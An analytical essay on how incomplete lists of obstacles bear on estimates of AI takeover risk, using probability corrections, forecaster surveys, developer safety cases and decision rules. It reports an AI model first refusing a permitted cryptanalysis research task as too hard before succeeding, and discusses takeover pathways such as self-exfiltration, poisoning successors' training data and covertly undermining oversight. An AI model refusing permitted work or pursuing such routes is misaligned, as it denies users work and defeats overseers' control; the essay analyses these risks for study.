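Slovic and colleagues report that during the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, operators repeatedly misdiagnosed the reactor's problems and took the wrong actions because of poor training and a badly designed control room. The accident partly vindicated the Reactor Safety Study, which had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk. An incomplete list can still be useful if people act on what it contains.

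At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators. Three reactors melted down. The same earthquake had disabled both sources of power, which had looked like separate defences.

Lists of defences can also be incomplete. After the Browns Ferry fire, the operators kept the reactor cool with pumps designed for other purposes, and the core did not melt. Similarly, people facing an attempted takeover might find defences that no sceptic had listed. An incomplete list of obstacles is therefore a reason for uncertainty in both directions, but it is still a problem for anyone who claims to have proved that takeover is impossible.

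### How often the impossible happens

People who distrust obstacle lists often cite the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who collected experts' mistaken claims in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). He concluded that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong.

One of his examples is the chemist Alexander Bickerton, who argued in 1926 that nobody could shoot a vehicle to the Moon. Bickerton pointed out that a gram of any material needs about 15,000 calories to escape from the Earth, while a gram of nitroglycerine releases less than 1,500. Both figures were about right, but most of a rocket's fuel does not need to escape, so a large amount of fuel can carry a small load to the Moon. Bickerton had found a real physical limit and wrongly assumed that every journey to the Moon would have to break it.

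Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, made a different mistake when he dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine" in a speech in September 1933. He was right about the methods he knew, which used more energy than they released, but he omitted the nuclear chain reaction. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of it soon after reading about the speech.

But Clarke chose such cases because the experts were wrong, so they cannot show how often experts are wrong. Slovic and colleagues quote the writer and pilot Richard Bach on two frightened passengers who had read about plenty of air crashes but never about a small plane landing safely. Correct claims of impossibility are similarly easy to overlook, because nothing happens afterwards.

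A list made in advance is a fairer example. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine solutions to three ancient problems in geometry (doubling the cube, trisecting the angle and squaring the circle) or any machine that was supposed to run forever. All four entries have held for 250 years. Mathematicians proved in the nineteenth century that nobody can solve the three problems with a compass and an unmarked ruler, and the conservation of energy rules out the machine. But the proofs apply only to those tools, and Archimedes already knew how to trisect an angle with a ruler that had two marks on it.

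Reports that a limit has been broken have also often been wrong. In 2011 physicists in Italy measured neutrinos that seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have, mainly because of a badly connected cable.

A critic of Clarke could also list many predicted breakthroughs that never came. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades, and there are still no fusion power stations. Clarke himself expected colonies on other planets by 2000. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He was wrong about the date, but anyone who concluded in 1985 that machines would never do skilled intellectual work was also wrong. These examples are as selective as Clarke's, and nobody has the complete record needed to calculate how often either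 kind of claim fails.

The reasons behind the claims are more informative. The French Academy's list has held because mathematical proofs and a well-tested law rule out exactly what people were trying to do. Rutherford generalised from the methods he knew, and Bickerton applied a law to something the traveller did not need to do. Obstacles such as slow experiments, monitoring and the need for human labour have no comparable proof behind them, but they may still hold for a long time, as many practical obstacles do.

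AI systems can also misjudge what is impossible. In 2026 a researcher at Anthropic asked the company's model Claude Mythos Preview to improve the known attacks on weakened versions of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The model at first refused because it considered further progress impossible, and wrote that the problem was "just genuinely hard", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*. After some encouragement, it found a method that improved on the best earlier attacks by a factor of 200 to 800. The full cipher remains secure. The new attack works on only seven of the ten rounds of scrambling in AES-128, and even then it needs an impractical amount of data, The Hacker News reports.

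## Estimating the risk a list leaves out

Nobody knows how often claims of impossibility fail, so a sceptic cannot look up an error rate for obstacle lists. A sceptic can still allow for error, though. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how to do this for disasters that experts consider extremely unlikely.

Suppose that scientists calculate the chance of some catastrophe as one in a billion. Strictly, that is the chance of the catastrophe if their argument is sound. They may have relied on a wrong theory, left something out of their model or made a slip in the arithmetic, and then the true chance could be quite different. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument's being sound. Then

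P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the chance of X if A is true. The scientists have calculated only P(X|A). If there is one chance in a thousand that their argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is, the second term comes to one in a million. The total is then about a thousand times the figure they published.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Physicists may be more reliable, but they also make mistakes when the stakes are high. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers at Los Alamos predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. They had left lithium-7's contribution out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15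 megatons, with fallout that killed a Japanese fisherman.

### Strange matter and black holes

Ord and colleagues tested their formula on particle colliders. Around 2000, some people feared that the RHIC, a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, might produce hypothetical "strange matter" that would convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years, and that the Moon and stars still exist. One influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation.

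That analysis needed around 30 steps. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be

1 − (1 − 0.0001)³⁰ ≈ 0.3%

which is more than a million times the risk the physicists had calculated.

In 2005, five years after the RHIC started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody is left to make observations on planets that were destroyed. After correcting for this, they put the risk even lower, at under one in a trillion per year. As far as anyone knows, the original conclusion was right even though the argument for it was unsound. An obstacle list may also reach the right conclusion through an unsound argument.

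When people later worried that the Large Hadron Collider might create black holes, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments. Such black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and then cosmic rays would already have shown whether they were dangerous. And if they were stable and uncharged, any that could swallow the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument covers the case where the previous one fails. Ord and colleagues consider this much safer than relying on a single chain of reasoning.

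According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. That may be a fair value for P(X|A), the risk if the arguments are sound, but nobody could justify it as the total risk, because the chance that three arguments all contain mistakes is far greater. People can know the very small chance that a given lottery ticket will win because a lottery is a simple machine designed to have known odds.

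### A list that implies one in 10,000

Suppose that an obstacle list implies a one in 10,000 chance that an AI's attempt at takeover would succeed. Suppose also that the list is 90 per cent likely to be sound, and that the chance would be 20 per cent if it is not. The total is

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.00009 + 0.02 ≈ 2%

More than 99 per cent of this total comes from the second term. Even if better evidence for every obstacle cut the risk implied by the list to one in a million, the total would still be 2 per cent. Raising the chance that the list is sound from 90 to 95 per cent would halve the total.

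The 20 per cent is well below 100 because the AI could still lose even if the list is unsound. If one obstacle is missing, the others might be enough to stop the AI, or people might come up with a defence that was not on the list. For example, if a flaw in the list leaves the AI a workable route 60 per cent of the time, and people fail to block that route in time in a third of those cases, the risk is 0.6 × ⅓, or 20 per cent.

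Other people will prefer other numbers. These are the totals for a list that implies one in 10,000, or 0.01 per cent:

| Chance that the list is unsound | Total if the risk is then 1% | Total if it is then 20% | Total if it is then 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.21% | 0.51% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 0.31% | 6.0% | 15% |

Even in the most favourable case, the total is twice what the list implies.

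A second argument would lower the estimated risk considerably if it were independent of the first. If each had a 10 per cent chance of being unsound, there would be only a 1 per cent chance that both were, and the total estimated risk would fall from 2 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. But two lists by people who have the same training and have read the same books will probably leave out some of the same things.

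### Six obstacles and one ability

The list's own figure can also be much too low if its authors treat the obstacles as independent. Suppose that an AI would have to overcome six obstacles and has a 50 per cent chance with each. If they are independent, it overcomes all six with a probability of

0.5⁶ = 1/64 ≈ 1.6%

Now suppose that there is a 30 per cent chance that the AI has some single ability that removes all six. To keep the chance of overcoming each obstacle at 50 per cent, an AI without the ability must have a chance q for which 0.3 + 0.7q = 0.5, so q is about 29 per cent. The probability of overcoming all six is then

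0.3 + 0.7 × 0.29⁶ ≈ 30%

This is nearly twenty times as high, although an expert who studied any one obstacle would give the same answer as before.

Codebreaking is a possible example of such an ability, since banks, software updates and private messages all depend on a few cryptographic methods. Thezvi's *AI #197* reports that in December 2026 the US government and several large technology companies urged a rapid move to new methods after advances in cryptography. An AI that could break the old methods would get through several apparently separate defences at once.

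The statistician Nate Silver made a well-known estimate of this kind in August 2015. He described six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50 per cent chance at each, and multiplied the chances to get about 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination. One result cannot prove the estimate wrong, but a candidate who survives the first few stages has probably shown some strength that will help with the rest.

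Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, multiplied six stages to estimate the risk from AI. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he gives the following chances:

1. 65 per cent that people will be able to build AI systems that plan, understand strategy and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, by 2070;
2. 80 per cent that they will have strong incentives to do so;
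3. 40 per cent that safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to use;
4. 65 per cent that some of the dangerous systems will seek power and cause over a trillion dollars of damage;
5. 40 per cent that this will go on to disempower humanity permanently;
6. 95 per cent that this would be an existential catastrophe.

The product is about 5 per cent. When he tried low and high values for every stage, it ranged from roughly 1 to 40 per cent.

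Only the fifth stage is mainly about whether obstacles would stop AI systems. Carlsmith's estimate of 40 per cent for that stage is far above the near-zero figure that a sceptic hopes to get from a list, though it assumes that AI systems have already done enormous damage.

Soares replied in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that this method tends to give answers that are much too low. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will put each stage near 50 per cent, so six stages give about 1 in 64 and three give about 1 in 8, whatever the subject. His own figures for a three-stage version were 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to about 77 per cent. He also showed that the same method can make survival look unlikely. If survival required at least 20 years to prepare (50 per cent), an easy technical problem (75 per cent) and a competent research community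 (60 per cent), humanity's chance would be only 22.5 per cent.

Carlsmith answered that some claims really have many parts. The chance that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them is tiny, and it would be a mistake to raise the estimate out of worry that multiplying so many probabilities had made it too low. He also doubted that survival strictly requires all three of Soares's conditions. He advised looking for anything that might link the stages and treating it as a separate stage.

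This seems right. Carlsmith's stages are conditional: each number assumes that the earlier stages have happened, so it is correct to multiply them. But the later numbers have to rise if the stages share a cause. In the example where all six obstacles depend on a single ability, an AI that has overcome the first has a 71 per cent chance of overcoming the second. The chances after that are 89, 96, 99 and 99.7 per cent, because each success makes it more likely that the AI has the ability. Few people who judge six stages one after another would reach 99 per cent by the fifth. Carlsmith said he was considering a higher figure for his fifth stage, since an AI that could do a trillion dollars of damage might well be able to do much more.

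### Counting what nobody has seen

Statisticians can sometimes estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a kind that nobody has recorded. Alan Turing devised the method while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. If there are N observations, and n₁ kinds have occurred exactly once, then

P(the next observation is of a new kind) ≈ n₁/N

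Suppose the police have records of 400 burglaries, and 12 methods appear in them only once. The chance that the next burglar will use an unrecorded method is about 12/400, or 3 per cent. If we took one burglary out of the records at random, there would be a 12 in 400 chance that the other 399 did not include its method. The next burglary is in much the same position as the one taken out, as long as burglars carry on as before.

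A burglar who has read the police records, and knows that every house has locks against the methods in them, will look for a method the police have never seen. The chance of a new method may then be close to 100 per cent. Similarly, an estimate from KataGo's training games would have made competent ring attacks look very rare, but it would no longer have held once an adversary set out to produce one.

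The method also has no takeover attempts to count, since no AI is known to have made one. It is better suited to accidents. A developer that logs its models' unintended misbehaviour could estimate how often new kinds will appear, though the estimate might not hold once it trains a different model.

### Learning that there was another possibility

Standard decision theory assumes that people can list every possibility in advance and that they learn by ruling some out. Someone who hears of a new strategy has to add a possibility instead. Economists and philosophers have developed a theory of unawareness to deal with such cases.

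In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule that they named reverse Bayesianism. When a person learns of a new possibility, they lower the probabilities of all the old ones in proportion. For example, a doctor who gives one diagnosis 60 per cent and another 40, and then learns of a third disease that deserves 20, should lower the first two to 48 and 32, which keeps their ratio at three to two.

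The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that this is not always rational. In one of their examples, a man sees his partner, who said she would be working late, enter his best friend's house. He suspects an affair. Then someone suggests that the two may be planning a surprise party for him. A party would explain the lie, so the suggestion should weaken his suspicion of an affair more than it weakens the idea that they are simply good friends. The new possibility changes how the evidence he already had bears on the other possibilities.

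A sceptic who learns of an omitted route often adds it to the list and keeps the same relative confidence in everything else, much as Karni and Vierø recommend. But the route may reveal a mistake that affects other entries too. After the first ring attack on KataGo, it would have been wrong to conclude that the program was otherwise as reliable as it seemed, because later attackers found more weaknesses.

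Karni and Vierø also describe people who know they are unaware of something. Such a person can assign a probability to "something I haven't thought of" and take it into account when choosing, even though they cannot describe its consequences. The theory explains how to keep their choices consistent, but the probability has to come from experience, such as how often similar lists have left out something important.

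### When developers argue that a model is not able

AI companies use obstacle lists too. An inability argument is a developer's case that a model is safe because it lacks the capabilities needed to cause a given harm. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, treat it as one of four ways to justify a system, alongside strong controls, the system's trustworthiness and the advice of credible AI advisers. It usually goes:

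1. To cause the harm, a model would need capability C.
2. Tests show that this model lacks C.
3. Therefore this model cannot cause the harm.

The first premise is false if the list omits a route that does not need C. The second is false if the model can do more than the tests revealed. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would rely on inability arguments at first and would need others once their models crossed the dangerous thresholds.

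Anthropic's reports show part of this change. In 2025 Anthropic was "moderately confident" that its model Claude Opus 4 could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without being caught, but it did not consider this and the model's apparent lack of dangerous goals sufficient on their own. In April 2026, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) still assessed a newer model's relevant capabilities, including how well it could keep secrets and reason in ways people cannot read. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August the company had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

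The August document, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), is unusual because it explicitly allows for what its list leaves out. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a forum post, explains the method. Anthropic names eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model copying itself to outside computers or poisoning the training data of its successors. It then divides the total expected harm into

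R = R(listed pathways) + R(unlisted pathways) + R(deliberately engineered misalignment)

The risk estimate for the listed pathways is roughly the probability of some form of misalignment, multiplied by the harm it would do and the probability that the company would fail to stop it.

Anthropic concludes that the second term is low because its list is good enough. The forum post calls this unsatisfying, since the argument amounts to the company saying it tried its best to think of everything. The criticism is fair, because even professional mechanics in the fault-tree experiments assigned too little probability to "all other problems". But a separate term at least gives critics a definite claim to dispute, which most obstacle lists do not.

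Factors in the model could also rise together from a common cause. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Several other claims depend on it, because finding no sign of secret misbehaviour is reassuring only if the models could not have hidden it. If the first claim is wrong, many of the factors that Anthropic rates as low would rise. Anthropic lists this possibility first among the limitations of its assessment.

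Company arguments have already turned out to be flawed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the argument in Anthropic's February report left out the danger of AI greatly accelerating research before automating it completely. Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reported that Anthropic revised a February verdict in August after finding that filters against biological weapons had been off for 11 months and 133 million exchanges with contractors. Given this record, a 90 per cent chance that a much broader list of obstacles is sound looks generous. But neither mistake led to a catastrophe, which is some reason to keep the risk if the list is flawed well below 100 per cent.

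Outside review helps, but reviewers who see only the company's own document cannot supply an independent argument. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on the August report. The reviewers could catch errors in that report's reasoning, but they had no separate data to check its facts.

### Tests that models outgrow

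An inability argument needs an upper limit on what a model can do, which is harder to establish than a lower limit. Completing a 20-hour task shows that a model can do it, but failing doesn't show that it can't, because the model might succeed with better instructions or more attempts. If a model passes every test, nobody knows where its limit is.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, April 2026) reported that METR could place one model's time horizon only between 5 and 66 hours. Harder tests would narrow such ranges, but they are expensive. The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and probably cost over a million dollars. Anthropic wrote that August that it was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model than in earlier ones, because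 its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

In November, Kinniment and colleagues found that public models' time horizons reached up to 27 hours and were doubling about every 3.6 months. Suppose that some harm would require a time horizon ten times as long as a model's present one. Ten is about 3.3 doublings, so at that rate the margin would last

3.3 × 3.6 ≈ 12 months

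A developer that took six months to write and review its argument would have used up half of this time.

An inability argument might stay true for longer if, as Naam argues, AI's abilities in real research are growing more slowly than METR's chart suggests. But the speed of research can also change quickly. Rodriguez recounts that in August Anthropic did not believe its AI had sped up research enough to make two years of progress in one. METR estimated about that rate for October.

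### Does the 20 per cent have any basis?

No experiment or record of past cases supports the 20 per cent in the worked example. But the second term is still part of the total even if we don't choose a number for it. If the list is 90 per cent likely to be sound, the total must lie between 0.009 per cent and just over 10 per cent.

The sceptic can still put the overall risk at exactly one in 10,000 only by assuming that the risk is one in 10,000 even when the list is unsound. The list then adds nothing, and the sceptic's confidence must come from something else, such as a general belief that civilisation is hard to overthrow. This belief may be reasonable, but the sceptic should argue for it directly.

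*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) offers a more practical reply, using the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after its launch in 1986. Engineers who had opposed the launch had no large trials from which to calculate exact probabilities. Such decisions usually depend on rough and disputed expert judgements, and nothing better is available when carrying on as before is also a choice.

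Ord and colleagues considered whether their own argument might be wrong. Even someone who thought it 90 per cent likely to be wrong would revise the original one in a billion to about

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷

or a hundred times the published figure. Doubts about the method therefore reduce the correction without removing it.

### The same correction for pessimists

The formula applies just as well to arguments for doom. Suppose that a pessimist's argument implies that a superintelligence would succeed 99 per cent of the time, that the argument is 90 per cent likely to be sound, and that the chance of success is 20 per cent if it is not. The total is

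0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.2 ≈ 91%

The chance that humanity holds out has risen from 1 per cent to 9. Ord and colleagues note that allowing for error raises very low estimates and lowers very high ones. It therefore counts against anyone who is nearly certain either way, but hardly affects someone who already puts the chance at 20 per cent.

Pessimists can also overlook obstacles. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress in the next 12 months. But METR warned that it "may be missing important bottlenecks" and that its understanding of them had changed several times as it received more data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said they were around 12 times as productive, while the models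 were improving only about twice as fast as before. The staff may have been exaggerating, or an obstacle nobody had listed may have been slowing the work.

The estimate should also count unforeseen moves by defenders, and the 20 per cent already includes an allowance for them. They probably deserve less weight than the attacker's unforeseen moves if the AI is much better at strategy, and more if people have capable AI systems that are loyal to them. But a sceptic who relies on defences that nobody has thought of yet is appealing to the unknown, which sceptics object to when pessimists do the same with routes of attack.

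### What forecasters estimate

Published estimates of AI catastrophe differ enormously, partly because they cover different events and periods. The first two rows below come from a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament in which experts debated with "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. The third comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers.

| Who | Event | Estimate |
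|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (2022) | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI experts in the same tournament | The same | 3% (median) |
| AI researchers (2023) | Extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, caused by AI | 5% (median) |
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | 5%, later above 10% |
| Christiano (September 2026) | Catastrophic loss of control within three years | 15% |
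| Soares | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | 77% or more |

*Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of Carlsmith's work, reports that he raised his estimate within about a year. The other figures, like Christiano's, depend partly on whether an AI would try. The people who gave them must therefore think that a superintelligence that did try would be more likely to succeed than these totals suggest, though most of them did not estimate that chance separately.

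The superforecasters' low figure deserves some respect because of their record, and months of debate with the experts hardly changed it. But they underestimated how fast AI would improve. They gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The institute later found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on such short-term questions and how much long-term risk they saw.

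More recently, too, AI has progressed faster than some forecasters expected. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 15 to 30 per cent in 2026, thezvi notes. But a forecaster can be wrong about the pace of progress and still be right that obstacles would hold. Nobody has been able to check judgements about the obstacles against results, and even a careful forecaster's estimate can vary. Carlsmith wrote that his central estimate moved between about 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood.

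## Choosing under unequal stakes

Estimates of the chance of takeover will probably go on varying, but a government can judge many precautions without an exact figure. It only needs to know whether the chance is above a certain threshold. Let L be the loss if an AI takes over, p the chance that this happens, r the share of the risk that a precaution would remove, and C the cost of the precaution. The precaution lowers the expected loss by r × p × L, so it is worth taking if

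r·p·L > C

Suppose that a precaution costs 2 per cent of everything at stake and would halve the risk. It is then worth taking if p is above

0.02 ÷ 0.5 = 4%

Two ministers who put the risk at 5 and 15 per cent can agree on this precaution without settling their dispute, but two who put it at 1 and 10 per cent cannot. When we allowed for error in the obstacle list that implied a risk of one in 10,000, we got nine totals, three of them above 4 per cent. Those totals are the chances that a takeover would succeed if an AI attempted one. If there is only a one in four chance that an AI will try, the highest total falls from 15 per cent to 3.75 per cent, and none of the nine reaches the threshold.

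Most precautions cost far less than 2 per cent of everything at stake. US agencies that write safety rules value a life at about $10 million, or about 180 times an average American's annual consumption, so 2 per cent of the value of a life is more than three years' consumption. Spending 1 per cent of national income for ten years would cost about $8,500 per person, or 0.085 per cent of the value of a life. If this halved the risk, the threshold would be 0.17 per cent.

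These values come from *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. He assumed a 1 per cent risk of extinction over about ten years, half of which people could remove by spending enough. He also assumed that spending a whole year's national income would remove half of the removable part. On these assumptions, it was best to spend 15.8 per cent of national income every year, even without counting future generations. In most of the other cases he tried, it was worth spending at least 1 per cent. The weak point is r, because nobody has measured how much safety a given sum buys. If the ten-year programme removed a twentieth of the risk instead of half, its threshold would rise from 0.17 to 1.7 per cent.

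### What ruin adds

Under the expected-loss rule, a 1 per cent chance of losing everything is as bad as a certain loss of 1 per cent. But people can recover from losing 1 per cent of what they have, while losing everything may be ruin, a loss after which nobody can make any further choices.

John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, showed in 1956 why this matters to someone who bets repeatedly. Suppose that a bet wins with probability p (here the chance of winning, not of takeover), pays b times the stake if it wins, and otherwise loses the stake. A gambler's money grows fastest in the long run if they stake this fraction of it each time:

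f = p − (1 − p)/b

If an even-money bet (b = 1) wins 60 per cent of the time, the gambler should stake 0.6 − 0.4, or 20 per cent, of their money. If it wins 99 per cent of the time, they should stake 98 per cent. Raising the prize brings f closer to p but never above it, so the gambler should not stake everything unless winning is certain.

A gambler who cared only about expected winnings would stake everything on the 60 per cent bet every time. After 20 rounds the average result would be 38 times the starting sum. But this average comes entirely from the one gambler in 27,000 who wins every round and ends up with a million times the starting sum. All the others have nothing. Someone who stakes 20 per cent of their money each round and wins 12 of the 20 rounds, the most likely number, finishes with about one and a half times the starting sum.

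Small risks of ruin also add up. The chance that a 1 per cent risk, run 20 times, leads to ruin at least once is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

A government that approved 20 new generations of AI, each because the risk was only 1 per cent, would have accepted a total risk of nearly one in five. This total assumes that the risks are independent, which is only partly plausible. If the doubt is about whether some obstacle exists, surviving the first few generations is evidence that it does. In the extreme case, where the obstacle either stops every generation or doesn't exist, the total risk stays at 1 per cent. But each generation is more capable than the last, so it could be the first able to get past a real obstacle.

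Humanity's position differs from that of Kelly's gambler. A gambler can stake a fifth of their money and keep the rest safe, but nobody can expose only a fifth of humanity to a superintelligence. A gambler can also keep what they have by refusing to bet, whereas people who refuse to build AI still face wars, pandemics and old age. Taken literally, Kelly's rule would forbid any avoidable chance of ruin, however small, including the chance of dying on a flight. The rule is also a result about many bets, and people may hand power to a superintelligence only once. So it gives a good reason not to accept the same risk repeatedly, but we can't use it to judge whether a single risk is too high.

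### Precaution and maximin

Governments already have a principle for dangers of unknown size, called the precautionary principle. The Rio Declaration, from a 1992 United Nations conference, states that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists who met at the 1998 Wingspread conference went further, calling for precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment and putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes both versions.

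Under the Rio version, a government could not ignore the risk of takeover merely because nobody had proved that takeover was possible. The Wingspread version goes further and would require AI developers to prove that the obstacles would prevent a takeover, which nobody can do by listing limits on individual routes.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks the strong version is useless as a guide because it forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. *The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein 2002) gives the example of a regulator who keeps new drugs off the market until companies have tested them extensively. This protects patients from unsafe drugs, but other patients die waiting for drugs that would have saved them. A ban on advanced AI could likewise cause deaths by delaying medical research.

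Some philosophers have tried to make precaution more exact with a rule called maximin: choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule this is far too timid. Suppose that one option is worth 7 or 6, depending on luck, and another is worth 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first, even if the second is 99 per cent likely to yield 15. Stephen Gardiner, who adapted the idea from John Rawls in 2006, therefore recommends maximin only under four conditions:

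1. nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably;
2. the people choosing care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
3. the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
4. the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

In Gardiner's example, one option means either winning $100 or being shot, and the other means either winning $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. Most people would sensibly take the second if they had no idea of the odds.

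Takeover meets the third condition. It arguably meets the first, since even Christiano considers any estimate of its probability subjective. The sceptic can offer an obstacle list as evidence that takeover fails the fourth because it is not a realistic possibility. Hopster, who defends a version of the precautionary principle, writes that everyone working on the principle seems to agree that far-fetched fantasies do not justify precaution. But the sceptic can call takeover a fantasy only if they are almost certain that the list is sound.

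The second condition is the hardest to meet, because most people care a lot about cures for cancer, and many care about getting richer. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, makes this objection to maximin in general. If avoiding the worst case costs almost nothing, nobody needs a special rule to justify doing so. If it costs a lot, a society that follows the rule could spend everything on preventing one catastrophe of unknown probability and have nothing left for harms that are 90 per cent likely. But Sunstein rejects the popular complaint that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion, because the complaint presupposes that people know the probabilities.

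Maximin may also give no reason to prefer either option, because the worst outcome is extinction whether or not people build a superintelligence. Without one, the world might be unable to stop a designed disease, which RAND could not rule out as an extinction threat.

A related rule, minimax regret, also counts the benefits people give up. Regret is the difference between what people get and the best they could have got by choosing otherwise. If takeover would mean a loss of 100 and success a gain of 10, going ahead risks a regret of 100 and halting risks a regret of 10, so the rule favours halting. If success would mean a gain of 1,000, the rule favours going ahead. But the rule leaves out anything people know about the odds.

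Sunstein advises asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much people lose by avoiding it. He admits that no simple rule settles the hardest cases. When the catastrophe is genuine, its probability is unknown, and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he finds strong protective measures reasonable. He accepts that people may then take too many precautions.

### The cost of waiting

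Vermeer's objection to shutting AI down, in Scientific American, amounts to saying that Gardiner's second condition fails, because people care about AI's benefits. He is right that they do, but whether the benefits justify the risk depends on how large both are. Let B be what people would gain if AI went well and L what they would lose if it went badly, both compared with never building it. Going ahead is better than never going ahead if (1 − p)B is more than pL, which means

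p < B/(B + L)

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gets a very high threshold from this kind of comparison. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by a superintelligence could keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400. B is then 1,360 years and L is 40, so going ahead increases life expectancy as long as the chance that everyone dies is below

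1,360 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 97%

He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because 170,000 people already die every day. If the AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 20/60, or 33 per cent.

Bostrom notes that p can also stand for the share of the population that dies. The same arithmetic would then favour killing 96 per cent of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would accept. A shared gamble differs partly because it gives everyone the same chance. But a surgery patient also consents to the risk, and most people have not been asked whether they accept the risk of developing superintelligence.

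The calculation leaves out everyone who has not been born yet. In a 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom counted them and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He argued that if civilisation could last for billions of years, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He excludes future people deliberately in the recent paper, and says that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

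People also have a choice besides building a superintelligence at once or never. Bostrom's next model lets them wait while research makes AI safer. If the initial risk is p₀, the risk shrinks at rate s, and people die at rate m₀ before the launch and m₁ after it, the best time to wait is

t = (1/s) ln[p₀(m₀ + s)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the initial risk is 20 per cent and falls by a fifth each year, the best wait is 3.2 years. The risk is then still about 10 per cent, but another year of waiting would lose more lives than it saved. Very slow progress also favours an early launch, because people would die during the wait while the risk barely fell.

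However, the model exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. To give people 40 more years on average, Bostrom assumes that 2.5 per cent of them die every year. But about 170,000 people die each day, which is 62 million a year, or less than 0.8 per cent of the world's population, because most people alive today are not old. With a death rate near the real one, the same formula gives a wait of roughly eight years and a risk at launch of 3 or 4 per cent. That is still a large gamble, but the result depends heavily on this simplification.

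### Growth against extinction

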